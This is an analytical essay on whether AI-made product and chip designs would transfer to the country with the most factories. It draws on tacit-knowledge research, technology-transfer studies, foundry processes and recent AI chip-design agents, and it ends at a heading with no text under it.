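# Whether AI-generated designs would flow to the country with the most factories

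## The question and what it depends on

Suppose an AI system in country A designs an industrial robot that is cheaper and more capable than any on the market, and country B has several times as many factories. If country B's factories can build the robot as soon as they have its design, country B may end up with most of the robots. If the robot works only when country A's own suppliers, machines and engineers build it, country A keeps the benefit of its better AI. Which outcome to expect is a question in the economics and governance of advanced AI, and it also arises for chips and weapons.

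People usually have in mind the United States, whose companies have the strongest AI models, and China, which has the largest manufacturing sector. The *leader* is the country with the best AI. The *follower* is a rival that may copy the leader's designs and may have more factories. The argument does not depend on the United States being the leader, and the roles could change.

### The argument in steps

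The case for expecting the follower to gain most runs like this:

1. AI makes good designs abundant. Work that once took a team of engineers years takes far less time, and a good design stops being a scarce thing.
2. A design is information. Copying a file costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact.
3. Information gets out, through spies, hackers, departing employees or the products themselves.
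4. A factory that has the design can make the product.
5. Once many countries have the same designs, factories are what limits output.
6. The country with the most factories therefore gains the most.

The conclusion depends on step 4, which is easy to overlook because in ordinary speech having a design and being able to make the product are nearly the same. If a design is not enough to make the product, a stolen file may be worth little, and we can learn little about who gains by counting factories.

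Step 3 has many historical precedents. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output, and he finds copying to be the most serious obstacle. A country at the technological frontier has to make discoveries, while countries behind it can adopt what already works, as Japan and China did during their decades of fast growth. Davidson thinks it is unrealistic to stop a rival from obtaining a few chips, phones or robots to take apart. One of his examples from AI is OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a graph showing how performance rose with computing time, and he thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build.

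The AI examples may make the argument look stronger than it is, though. A training method is almost entirely information, so a rival that learns of it can try it on computers it already has, but building a robot also takes gearboxes, motors and a production line. Davidson says he is less sure about the strength and speed of copying than about anything else in the essay, and other writers dispute how fast copying could happen.

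Step 6 matters more if growth speeds up. Some researchers expect an *industrial explosion*, a period in which AI and robots build more factories and robots at an accelerating rate. In the simplest model in the Forethought essay, a country's output at time t is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment then equals kY, so it rises with the size of the economy. A country that starts with twice the output of another needs half as long to double it, and the gap between them widens without any further advantage. In such a world an early surplus of factories would be worth far more than it is today. The model leaves out trade and copying, both of which Davidson goes on to add as objections, and it treats output as a single quantity when a real economy needs many different products at once. He also notes that most economists do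 not expect even an AI that could do all human work to speed up growth very much.

One objection applies earlier, to the assumption in step 1 that an AI can design products at a distance from the factory. *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels*, a chapter on Chinese industrial policy by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, argues that important innovations often happen on the factory floor and that innovation follows manufacturing. It describes China's manufacturing base as an "industrial commons", a shared stock of suppliers and skills that any Chinese firm can draw on. The carmaker BYD, for instance, started out making mobile phone batteries, and China's electric-car industry grew out of such battery makers together with a large existing car industry. If the commission is right, a country with many factories has an advantage in designing products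 as well as making them, and the follower may need the leader's designs less than the argument implies. However, the chapter also reports that product design and the production of specialised high-end components still take place largely in the United States and other advanced economies, so design has not yet fully followed manufacturing.

### What a design is and what a factory adds

A *design* is the information that specifies a product: drawings, code, layouts, materials and tolerances (how much a part may differ from the drawing and still be acceptable). The design of the robot in country A would give the shape and alloy of each section of the arm, the type of gearbox at each joint and the software that moves the arm. It does not have to explain how to cast the arm without cracks or what to do when one gearbox in five comes out noisy.

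That second sort of information is *process knowledge*, whatever a producer knows about making a thing reliably, written down or not. Some of it is a *process recipe*, the ordered steps and machine settings a factory uses to make a product. Some of it is *tacit knowledge*, which people have gained through practice and have not put into words or data, such as a machinist's ability to hear that a cutting tool is wearing out. A factory also needs *tooling*: the machines, moulds, test equipment and software of the production line.

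A *foundry* is a company that manufactures chips designed by others. It gives its customers a *process design kit*, a set of files describing what its process can make and how the result will behave. Designers use the kit to produce a *layout*, the final geometric description of the chip, usually in a file format called GDSII. The layout is then used to make masks, the patterned plates through which light prints the circuit onto silicon.

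A design is *portable* if a factory other than the intended one can turn it into a working product with modest extra cost and delay. Step 4 amounts to the claim that designs made by advanced AI will be portable to the follower's factories. Portability is a matter of degree and depends as much on the factory as on the design. Drawings for a robot might be portable to a plant in Japan that has made similar robots for thirty years but useless to a plant that has never made one.

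Differences in *yield*, the share of manufactured units that work, can cancel out one country's advantage in factories even when both countries have the same design file. The number of working units is the number of production lines times the units each line starts times the yield. Suppose country B has four times as many lines as country A, all of the same size. If country A's yield is 80 per cent and country B's is 20 per cent, the two countries produce the same number of working units, but country B uses four times as much material.

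### Three ways a design can move

A follower can copy a design against the owner's will by stealing the files or by *reverse engineering*, which means examining a product to work out how it is designed or made. A thief gets the drawings but can't consult the people who drew them. An engineer who takes a robot apart can measure a working example, but has to infer which dimensions mattered and how the maker treated the metal. Without the owner's help, success depends on how portable the design is and how much process knowledge the follower already has.

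The owner can also sell the design or license it, which means letting others use it for a fee. A willing seller can supply much that a thief would not get, such as recipes, tooling, lists of suppliers, and engineers who stay until the production line runs properly. A buyer may therefore be able to make a product from a design that would be nearly useless as a stolen file. The drawback for the owner, besides the competition, is that the buyer learns how to do the work.

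Under contract manufacture, the owner keeps the design, pays a factory elsewhere to make the product, and decides how many units to order and who receives them. The chip industry has worked this way for decades. According to *Production Patterns of Knowledge- and Technology-Intensive Industries*, a survey by NCSES, the statistical centre of the US National Science Foundation, chip design and production began to separate in the late 1970s and early 1980s, as foundries appeared in Taiwan and elsewhere in Asia, some of them making chips for companies that only designed them. An owner may also set up its own plant abroad. Airbus opened a second final assembly line for its A320 airliners in the Chinese city of Tianjin in October 2025, and about 200 Chinese suppliers support its commercial aircraft production, according to Lyu and Chen (2026) in *China's industrial progress opens doors for the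 world*, a commentary for the state news agency Xinhua.

Contract manufacture separates where production takes place from who gains from it, which the argument treats as the same thing. A chip company can collect most of the profit on a chip that a foundry on another continent makes. This is one reason why Davidson's expectation that most manufacturing will take place outside the United States, even if it leads in AI, does not settle which country gains more. But the design's owner keeps control of the goods only as long as the government of the country where they are made lets them leave. For weapons, or anything else that matters in a war, the location of the factory may matter more than who owns the design.

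### Factories, robots and the gap in AI

The usual measure of manufacturing is value added, which is the value of what factories produce minus the cost of the materials, energy and services they buy. According to the NCSES figures, China accounted for 34.4 per cent of the world total in 2024, twice the United States' 17.2 per cent. Other estimates of China's share are lower. *Measuring China's Manufacturing Might*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives 28 per cent for 2023, still more than the United States, Japan and Germany together, and Lyu and Chen give nearly 30 per cent for 2025. These figures all measure money, not units, so they may understate the output of a country that makes cheap goods in very large numbers.

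The gap is wider for robots. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2025) counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China and 34,200 in the United States in 2024, a ratio of nearly nine to one. For 2025, IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports 354,000 in China, or 59 per cent of installations worldwide, and almost 38,500 in the United States. China had about five times as many robots already at work as the United States in 2024, a smaller gap than in new installations. These numbers show where factories are automating, but not exactly who can make robots. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55 per cent of the robots installed in China in 2025, and foreign suppliers the rest.

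The lead in AI is a matter of months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, it identified the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed American model, had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by then its successor scored 368. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a somewhat longer lag, about 4.4 months, from data on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

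Three months is short compared with the time it takes to build a factory. If AI's skill at designing robots improves as fast as these general scores, a follower could wait about three months and have its own AI produce a design as good as the one it might have stolen. The argument would then not depend on theft, but it would still depend on step 4, since a design from the follower's own AI also has to work in a real plant. The true gap may be wider. As Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, and a general index is at best a rough guide to skill in mechanical engineering or chip design.

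### Capacity in one product is not capacity in another

A country's share of all manufacturing says surprisingly little about what it can make of any particular thing. The NCSES figures for 2024 vary widely from one group of products to the next:

| Share of world value added, 2024 (per cent) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing | 34.4 | 17.2 |
| Electrical equipment | 55.0 | 8.8 |
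| Machinery not classified elsewhere | 36.2 | 13.6 |
| Computers, electronics and optical products | 29.6 | 22.5 |
| Weapons and ammunition | 10.8 | 20.4 |
| Aircraft and spacecraft | 9.8 | 51.4 |

Even these groups are broad. Military vehicles, for example, are grouped with railway equipment, so the weapons row covers only part of what an army buys. China's share of that combined group is 39.6 per cent. China's position in aircraft is weaker than a count of finished planes would suggest, because the C919, China's first home-grown rival to the Boeing and Airbus single-aisle jets, relies heavily on parts from the United States and other countries, as CSIS notes.

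Advanced chips are the clearest example. China has 29.5 per cent of world value added in the NCSES category for semiconductors and other electronic components, ahead of Taiwan with 22.5 and the United States with 19.0. But that category combines simple components with the most advanced processors, so China's lead doesn't show that it could build whatever chip an AI might design. SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4 per cent of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, close behind Samsung's 5.9 per cent, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026).

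Much of that business is in older types of chip. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that Chinese foundries ran at full capacity and raised prices on these chips in the first half of 2026, largely because of Chinese customers. The gap remained in the most advanced chips and in the equipment for making them: lithography machines, which print the circuits, and the most precise measuring instruments.

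AI chips need the newer processes, which in China means SMIC's "7-nanometre-class" lines. The label refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, reported that fifteen companies were competing for these lines and judged the shortage to be a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than the ability to design them. Step 5 of the argument holds here because factories do limit output, but China is short of these factories despite having the world's largest manufacturing sector. Another good design, wherever it came from, would have to wait for the same capacity.

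## What a design file leaves out

Even for a single machined part, a factory must do a lot of work to get from a design to a product, but the argument for the follower assumes that having the design is enough. Suppose a factory in country B has only the drawing of the aluminium housing that holds a bearing in one joint of country A's robot. The drawing shows the housing's shape, the alloy and the diameter of the bearing hole, which is 62 millimetres with a tolerance of 0.03 millimetres, less than the thickness of a human hair.

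### From drawing to working part

The factory first has to buy metal. Plate from two mills can meet the same alloy standard but bend by different amounts when a machine cuts metal away from one side, because rolling and heat treatment leave stresses inside it. An experienced shop knows which mills sell plate that stays flat.

Someone then has to choose the order of operations, because the drawing shows only the finished shape. Several sequences look equally good on paper, but if a machinist bores the hole to its final size before hollowing out the back of the housing, the metal moves and the hole is no longer round. Machinists usually avoid this by cutting the whole part roughly to shape, letting it settle and making the precise cuts last.

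The shop also needs a *fixture*, the device that holds the part during cutting. A thin housing cut round in a tight vice can become oval when the machinist opens the vice. The right speed, depth of cut and flow of coolant depend on the machine as well as the metal. A heavy, stiff machine can make a cut that would cause a lighter one to vibrate and leave ripples in the surface.

Inspection results depend on the part's temperature. Aluminium expands by about 23 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, so if the housing is still 10 degrees warm from cutting, its hole measures about 0.014 millimetres too large. That error is nearly half the tolerance, so a shop that measures warm parts will accept bad ones and throw away good ones.

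Even with a design file, some parts will fail. The hole in a bearing housing may be too large because the tool has worn, a sliver of metal got under the fixture or the machine had not warmed up. Each cause needs a different fix, and finding the cause takes either a series of trials or someone who has seen the fault before. The factory may also want to know whether a housing slightly outside the tolerance would work. A drawing gives tolerances but rarely the reasons for them. The designer may have chosen 0.03 millimetres because the bearing would fail with a looser tolerance, or out of habit. If the factory can't ask the designer, it has to treat every tolerance as essential, which is expensive, or find out by experiment which ones matter.

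A shop that has made similar housings for years would solve these problems quickly, but one without that experience could spend months on them. The housing is also one of the easier parts of a robot.

### Secret, unrecorded and unwritable knowledge

The original maker has already written down some of what the factory has to add. Company files hold machine settings, fixture drawings, supplier lists, inspection plans and chip recipes like those at issue in South Korea's prosecution of former Samsung employees. Companies guard this material closely. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, found that American firms hesitated more over sending processes abroad than products, because they thought it much harder to tell whether a foreign firm was illegally imitating a process. But only secrecy protects a written recipe, which is as easy to copy as a drawing once it leaks.

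Much process knowledge is unrecorded only because nobody thought it worth recording. The innovation scholar Eric von Hippel gives an example in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994), from an interview about copying a gravity-wave detector. The way the builder glued on his sensors might turn out to be critical, and he might forget to mention that his technician always weighed them down with a copy of *Physical Review*. One sentence would be enough to pass this on, but the builder would not know he had left it out, and a thief would not find it in any file.

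Skill is harder to pass on. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whom von Hippel quotes, observed that people can follow rules without knowing them. Swimmers stay afloat partly because they don't fully empty their lungs when they breathe out, and most are unaware of this. Someone who studies a skill can sometimes write down its rules. But reading the rule doesn't teach anyone to swim, and a machinist who has read a description of how a worn tool sounds still has to learn to recognize the sound.

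Companies can partly choose how much knowledge to leave unwritten. Von Hippel describes firms that paid to turn their experts' knowledge into software, and makers of custom chips that built the limits of their production process into design programs for their customers. He argues that a company has the most reason to do this with information that many people will ask for. A leader that wanted many factories to make its designs would therefore have reason to write more down, which would also make its files more valuable to a thief.

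### Building a laser from published accounts

The best-known evidence on unwritten knowledge comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, whose paper *The TEA Set* (1974) followed laboratories trying to build a new gas laser. The TEA laser ran at atmospheric pressure, while nobody else had got past about half that. Its builders had to send an even electrical discharge through the gas without the discharge collapsing into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory had the laser working in 1968 and announced it in 1970. It was small and cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

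In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff and later visited five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Several people had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but he met nobody who had succeeded, even with unpublished reports. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Of the twelve transfers of knowledge he traced, four involved a person moving for some length of time. His interviewees described two cases of advice from people who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and it did not work in either.

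The interviews contain examples of all three sorts of missing knowledge. Scientists kept some of it secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that an article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and another scientist said he told visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Other knowledge was missing because nobody had recognised its importance. One laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer (its resistance to changes in current), which people then thought insignificant. A Canadian visitor noticed its role only because he had met the problem before. Even the inventors did not fully understand the device, and one scientist had four conflicting theories of how it worked.

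The electrodes in one version of the laser are a real counterpart to the bearing housing. The laboratory that supplied the design gave others equations for the curved shape and the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape with templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well. Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000, as much as a whole laser might cost. The design was complete, but the recipients didn't know that the precision was unnecessary.

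This proves less about stolen designs than people sometimes think. The early articles were claims to have been first, and their writers left things out on purpose, so a thief with the laboratory's own drawings would have started with more. A later article included scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool, but one American laboratory still began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances. Collins also warned that his case probably suited his thesis unusually well, since the field was new and the work was done by hand. Two laboratories, one British and one French, were no more than six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version of the laser. Skilled groups could develop it largely by their own work, which suggests that missing know-how delayed them by months rather than decades.

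The delay can be much longer. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins reported that Western scientists did not manage to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor until 1999, about twenty years after they were made. The quality factor is a measure of how little energy a vibrating crystal loses. He blamed missing tacit knowledge for at least some of the delay. In a *Physics Today* interview (2021), he still compared science to learning a language or a culture rather than to passing on pieces of information.

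The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi extended this reasoning to nuclear weapons in 1995. They argued that if building the weapons depends on highly specific tacit knowledge, and the people who have it die without training successors, the weapons would in a sense be "uninvented". A later generation would have to learn to build them much as the original inventors did. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought this would still be possible, but much harder than people commonly suppose. Their case assumes that the experts are gone, whereas a follower that steals a design today can try to hire people who worked on it.

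### What transfer costs when both sides want it

Collins's scientists were often competitors, so it is hard to separate the difficulty of the task from their reluctance to help. In *Technology transfer by multinational firms* (1977), the economist David Teece studied companies that wanted the transfer to succeed. According to von Hippel's summary, Teece looked at 26 projects to get a manufacturing technology from a plant in one country working at a plant in another. He counted the cost of passing on and absorbing methods of organisation, quality control and manufacturing procedures. He excluded knowledge contained in machinery, blueprints and technical specifications, so he measured something close to the cost of transferring what a design file leaves out.

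The cost of transferring know-how ranged from 2 to 59 per cent of a project's total cost, with an average of 19 per cent. On a 100 million dollar project, the average would be 19 million, even with the blueprints available and a seller there to answer questions. At 2 per cent, the design can be moved with little extra spending, but at 59 per cent, the know-how costs more than the rest of the project combined.

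These figures could be too low or too high for a follower. Companies went ahead with all 26 projects, and transfers that looked hopelessly expensive presumably never started, which would make the average too low. But a follower with a large and varied manufacturing sector may be better prepared than some of the plants that received technology in the 1970s. In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, reprinted in 2008, Teece studied twenty projects to set up plants abroad with American technology and found that finishing sooner cost more. Trying to keep up with a fast-moving leader would therefore raise a follower's costs.

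Von Hippel calls information *sticky* when it is expensive to move to the place where someone needs it, in a form that person can use. Tacit skill is one cause, and the amount of information can be another. He and Marcie Tyre studied 27 failures in machines that assemble circuit boards. The engineers who had designed the machines worked in a laboratory two or three hours' drive from the plants. To diagnose a fault, they went to the plant to watch the machine and run tests, returned to the laboratory to study the results, and often went back to the plant for more tests. The work moved between the two places about twice per fault on average, and seven times in at least one case.

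Each fact the engineers needed was easy to carry back, but they couldn't tell which facts they needed until they had investigated on site. Sending everything in advance would have meant describing almost the whole plant. A robot factory in country B would have the same problem in reverse, with the fault in front of it and the designers out of reach.

### What imitation costs without help

Other research, which measured how much companies spend to imitate a rival's product, is much more favourable to the follower. Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first such study in 1981. They asked American companies in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery about 48 new products that other firms had copied legally or might copy. They defined imitation cost broadly, to include everything from research and prototypes to plant investment and the start of manufacturing and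 marketing, and compared it with what the original innovator had spent.

As Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as innovation on average and took about 70 per cent as long. Patents did not prevent it, as other firms imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years. But the cost varied widely, and for about half of the products it was either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent of what the innovator had spent. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation. Mansfield often traced this to the innovator's superior know-how, built up in making related products, which patents do not disclose and rivals cannot easily acquire. The figures are the innovators' own estimates, and 14 of the 48 products had not yet been imitated.

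A larger survey supports the same conclusion. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked executives in about 130 American lines of business what it would take to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to have a significant effect on the market. The table shows the median industry's answers for unpatented innovations, except in the last column, which also covers patented ones.

| Innovation | Cost, as a share of the innovator's R&D cost | Time | Firms able to do it |
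|---|---|---|---|
| Major new product | 51–75% | 1–3 years | 3–5 |
| Major new process | 51–75% | 1–3 years | 3–5 |
| Typical new product | 26–50% | 6 months to 1 year | 6–10 |
| Typical new process | 51–75% | 6 months to 1 year | 6–10 |

The last column bears on the idea that the country with the most factories gains the most. The executives thought that even within an industry, only a handful of firms could duplicate a major innovation, so a country's total number of factories may matter less than whether it has one of those firms.

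In a few industries, duplication was very expensive even though patents gave little protection. These included guided missiles, electric welding equipment, and the group that covers speed changers, drives and gears. Robots need parts from the last group in nearly every joint. Levin and colleagues suggest that these products are so complex that reverse-engineering them is inherently expensive. Similarly, Scherer (2015) says that imitating a new airliner may take as much money and time as developing the original, and that even a new product may depend on production tricks that are not obvious.

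The executives rated ways of learning about a rival's technology on a scale from 1 to 7. Reverse engineering scored 4.8 for products but only 4.1 for processes. Independent research scored slightly higher than every other method for both. Von Hippel cites several economists who found that a firm needs related knowledge of its own before it can use anyone else's, which may explain why research rated so well even as a way to learn about a rival's technology. A follower with strong engineers would therefore get much more from a stolen design than one that had stopped designing things itself.

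### What a stolen file would save

None of these studies covers a factory that has a rival's complete design but no help from the rival. Collins's laboratories mostly had articles and conversations. Teece's companies had both the design and the help. Mansfield's imitators had neither, apart from what they could learn legally, so a thief with the drawings should usually do better than they did. Subtracting one study's percentage from another's would not show how much better, because the percentages measure different things. Mansfield's figure includes the cost of a plant, while Levin's survey compares the copier's costs with research and development alone. Teece's figure is a share of the cost of the whole transfer project.

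The evidence is also old and covers only human engineers. A modern design file may include things that a 1970s blueprint did not, such as a three-dimensional model and the program that drives the cutting machine. But many products have also become more complicated since then, so more can go wrong in making them.

AI might raise the cost of imitation relative to innovation even if nobody learned anything about manufacturing from it. Suppose an innovator spends 50 million dollars on research and design and another 50 million on plant, tooling and start-up. An imitator spends only 15 million on research and design but the same 50 million on the rest, so its total is 65 per cent of the innovator's, which matches Mansfield's average. If AI then makes research and design ten times cheaper for both, the innovator spends 55 million and the imitator 51.5 million, or 94 per cent as much.

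In this example, copying saves only 6 per cent, down from 35, so a follower with capable AI of its own would have little reason to steal. It would spend nearly all its money on plant, tooling and start-up, and a better design would do little to reduce its total cost unless AI made those cheaper too.

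## How closely a chip design is tied to one factory

The last stages of chip design use measurements from one particular production line, so a chip designer, unlike the designer of a bearing housing, can't finish without knowing which factory will make the product. How useful a stolen chip design is to another factory therefore depends on which files the thief has.

### From specification to masks

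A chip starts as a *specification*, a description of what it should do. A specification for a 32-bit processor that runs a certain set of instructions would suit any factory. Only the targets for speed, size and power depend on what the factory can make.

Engineers then write *logic code*, which describes the numbers a chip holds and how they change at each tick of its clock. Most of this is independent of the factory too, since multiplication works the same way on every production line. But the code also relies on guesses about how fast the transistors will be. Each step must finish before the next tick, so the slowest chain of operations, the *critical path*, limits the clock rate. Designers who expect slow transistors divide the work into more steps, each shorter. Most chips also need memory arrays and circuits for sending signals off the chip, and designers usually buy these blocks ready-made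 for one factory process.

Software next converts the code into a *gate list*, which specifies the small components that each perform one simple logical operation, and the connections between them. It picks the gates from a *standard cell library*. Vangala, who designed such a library for a thesis at Arizona State University, describes one as a collection of basic parts for layout software to choose from. The library records each gate's shape, delay and power use on one manufacturing process, so the gate list no longer suits every factory. But software can convert the list fairly easily by swapping each gate for its nearest equivalent in another library. For example, a gate that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1 does the same job in any library.

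The process design kit matters most at the layout stage, when software decides where every gate and wire goes. Arizona State University's *ASAP*, a kit for teaching and research, has the usual contents: models of how the transistors behave, a program that checks a layout against the manufacturing rules, another that checks whether the layout matches the intended circuit, and data for calculating how much the wires will slow the signals. The rules set how narrow each feature can be and how close it can come to its neighbours. For example, the kit for a 28-nanometre process may set the minimum length of a transistor's gate at 0.028 micrometres (Li, 2026, *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design*). Another foundry has different rules and often different wiring layers, so engineers have to redo the layout to make the chip there.

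Li, who works at the chip-design company Nova Silicon, points out that the models in a process design kit must be calibrated against real devices and test chips, because equations don't capture effects such as the resistance of a particular factory's contacts. Calibration is a serious obstacle for a new foundry, but an established one already has a kit for its own process.

The designer's work ends at *tape-out*, the handover of the finished layout for manufacture. Nam (2026), in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*, lists the next steps as more checks, masks, sample chips for the customer to test, and mass production. When making the masks, the foundry slightly changes the shapes in the layout to correct for the way light blurs small features, and these corrections are specific to its own equipment.

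Logic code is easy to transfer, as when AMD licensed a processor design to the Chinese company Hygon, but masks can't be used at another factory. Another factory can't manufacture directly from a stolen layout either, but software can trace which transistors the layout connects and recover the gate list. Engineers could then convert that list for a different process, though they would have to redo the layout.

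### What AI agents have designed so far

An AI agent can now go through all the design stages by itself. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave their company's agent a 219-word list of requirements for a simple processor, manuals, and a program that simulates correct behaviour. The agent wrote a design proposal and then the code, and ran test programs on its processor and the reference simulator. When the results differed, it looked for the fault. In one case the processor was still carrying out instructions it should have skipped after a jump. Once the tests passed, the agent produced layouts, read the timing reports and rewrote the code to shorten the critical path. After 12 hours it had several versions. The best would run at 1.48 GHz, a little below the 1.6 GHz target, and would be about as fast as an Intel Celeron from 2011.

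The agent made these layouts with ASAP7, the Arizona State kit. The university and researchers at the processor designer Arm developed it to predict what a 7-nanometre process would be like, before the industry had one. It matches no production line, and the university's page describes designs made with it as "not manufacturable". Someone who stole the processor's layout could not have it made anywhere, and the 1.48 GHz clock rate is a forecast for transistors that don't exist. A real foundry could use the logic code, but someone would have to produce a new gate list and layout with that foundry's kit, and the clock rate would change.

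So the experiment is good evidence that AI can design a chip quickly, including its layout, but it doesn't show how well a finished design would work in a factory. The agent also needed very exact directions. When Krishna and colleagues left out one line about how many clock ticks an instruction should take, the agent sometimes produced a much worse processor.

*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, May 2026) reported that a new version of the agent, using newer models, could handle tasks 80 times as large. Starting from a published description of the mathematics, the agent took about 80 hours to design a circuit that compresses the working memory of language models. The circuit was designed to run at 125 MHz on an FPGA, an off-the-shelf chip whose logic the user can rearrange. Krishna and colleagues estimated that it would take up 5.7 square millimetres on a 16-nanometre process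 at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, but they tested it in simulation.

An experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the best measure of how much of an AI's work carries over from one manufacturing process to another. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) had AI agents improve an open-source processor core that Berkeley researchers had developed over more than a decade. In under a month, the agents raised the work the core does per clock tick by 85 per cent and its clock rate by 27 per cent, making it 2.34 times as fast.

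The 27 per cent applied to SkyWater's 130-nanometre process, an old one with a public kit. Foundries supply modern kits under confidentiality agreements, so the Berkeley team could not show one to the agents. When the researchers themselves tried the finished core with a commercial 16-nanometre kit, its critical path was about 14 per cent longer than the original core's. The agents had tuned the code to SkyWater's process, and that tuning slowed the clock at 16 nanometres. But the gain in work per tick comes from the logic, so it should carry over. Together, the figures imply that the new core would still be about 1.6 times as fast as the old one at 16 nanometres.

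None of these three projects has reported a manufactured chip. Cui and colleagues ran more than 30 trillion instructions on specialised hardware that emulates their core clock cycle by clock cycle. This is a demanding test of the logic, but the clock rates are estimates from design software.

AI has helped design chips that companies have manufactured. AlphaChip, a Google system that learns where to place the large blocks of a chip, has produced layouts for several generations of Google's AI processors, but placement is only one step of the work, and human engineers did much of the rest. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, December 2025) reported that no agent based on a language model had yet taken an industrial-grade chip to tape-out without human help. Smaller designs had reached tape-out. In 2023, researchers at New York University designed a tiny 8-bit processor in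 conversation with a chatbot and sent it for manufacture at 130 nanometres.

### Moving a chip from one foundry to another

Companies sometimes have two foundries make the same chip, and these cases show what moving a design between factories involves when everyone cooperates. A current example is Tesla's AI5, a processor for its cars and robots that the company renamed SI5 in November 2026. TrendForce (2025) reported that TSMC would make it on a 3-nanometre process and Samsung on a 2-nanometre one. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the two versions would differ slightly because the foundries "translate designs to physical form differently" (Tom's Hardware, *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6 will be made at both Samsung*). The aim was for Tesla's software to run identically on both.

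Musk announced in April 2026 that Tesla had taped out the AI5 design to both TSMC and Samsung. According to Nam, Samsung then worked on adapting it to its own process, and in July a Samsung engineer wrote that the company's version had reached tape-out. *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (Shilov, 2026) puts this several months after TSMC's tape-out. Samsung had the designer's help and its own design kit, so a follower with a stolen file would probably need longer if it relied on human engineers. However, these dates don't reliably show how long the work took, because nobody has published when Samsung began. A mark on a prototype that Musk showed also suggests that Samsung had produced it in South Korea in late March, before the reported tape-out.

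Tesla had planned for both foundries to make its later AI6 chip as well, but now plans to have Samsung make the AI6 and TSMC make a separate AI6.5, according to Mujtaba in *Tesla Pulls 2nm AI Chip Production Onto US Soil*.

In 2015 Apple used two foundries to make the A9, the processor in the iPhone 6s. Samsung made it on a 14-nanometre process and TSMC on a 16-nanometre one. Samsung's version was about 8 per cent smaller, and some owners thought that phones with TSMC's version ran longer on a charge. Apple said that battery life in ordinary use differed by only 2 to 3 per cent. Evidently a chip can be laid out for a second foundry without losing much performance when the two foundries are at a similar level.

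Companies rarely publish what it costs to move a design to another factory, but the cost of a new design sets an upper limit. Krishna and colleagues estimate that designing a leading-edge chip costs well over 400 million dollars and takes 18 to 36 months. They note that more than half the money often goes on *verification*, checking that the chip does what it should. A version for another factory can reuse much of that work because the logic stays the same, but it still needs a new layout, new timing checks and new masks. In their second paper, Krishna and colleagues cite an estimate of over 30 million dollars for one set of masks for TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Moving a leading-edge chip might therefore cost from about 30 million to 200 million dollars. An older process would be much cheaper.

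### What a finished chip reveals

A follower without any design files can buy the chip and take it apart. Specialists remove the packaging, strip away one layer at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope and match up the images to trace the wiring. Several companies do this legally and sell the results. For example, TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* covers the chip's manufacturing process, wiring layers, memory cells and production cost.

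Even a photograph of the whole chip shows its size and general layout. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compared pictures of the Ascend 910 and its successor, the 910B. The 910 has 32 *AI cores*, the repeated blocks that do most of the calculation, while the 910B appears to have 25 of a new type. But the pictures did not make clear how the new cores were better.

In principle, the whole gate list can be recovered from images of every layer of the chip. But a large AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, with features a few nanometres wide, and misreading one connection may be enough to make a copy fail. AI that is good at interpreting images should make recovering the list much cheaper. The AI would then have to group billions of gates into units that an engineer can understand and change, because the chip does not contain the original logic code, with its names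 and comments.

The designers' tests of the chip and most of the software that runs on it are also missing. Microscopes can identify materials and measure layer thickness, but they don't show the temperatures, gases and timings that produced the layers. Nor can anyone tell from a finished chip how many others the foundry threw away.

A company that already designs chips may benefit most from learning a rival's general plan, such as the number of cores, the amount of memory and the connections between them. The rival spent a long time testing those choices, and the company can imitate them without tracing every wire.

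### Re-laying a stolen design

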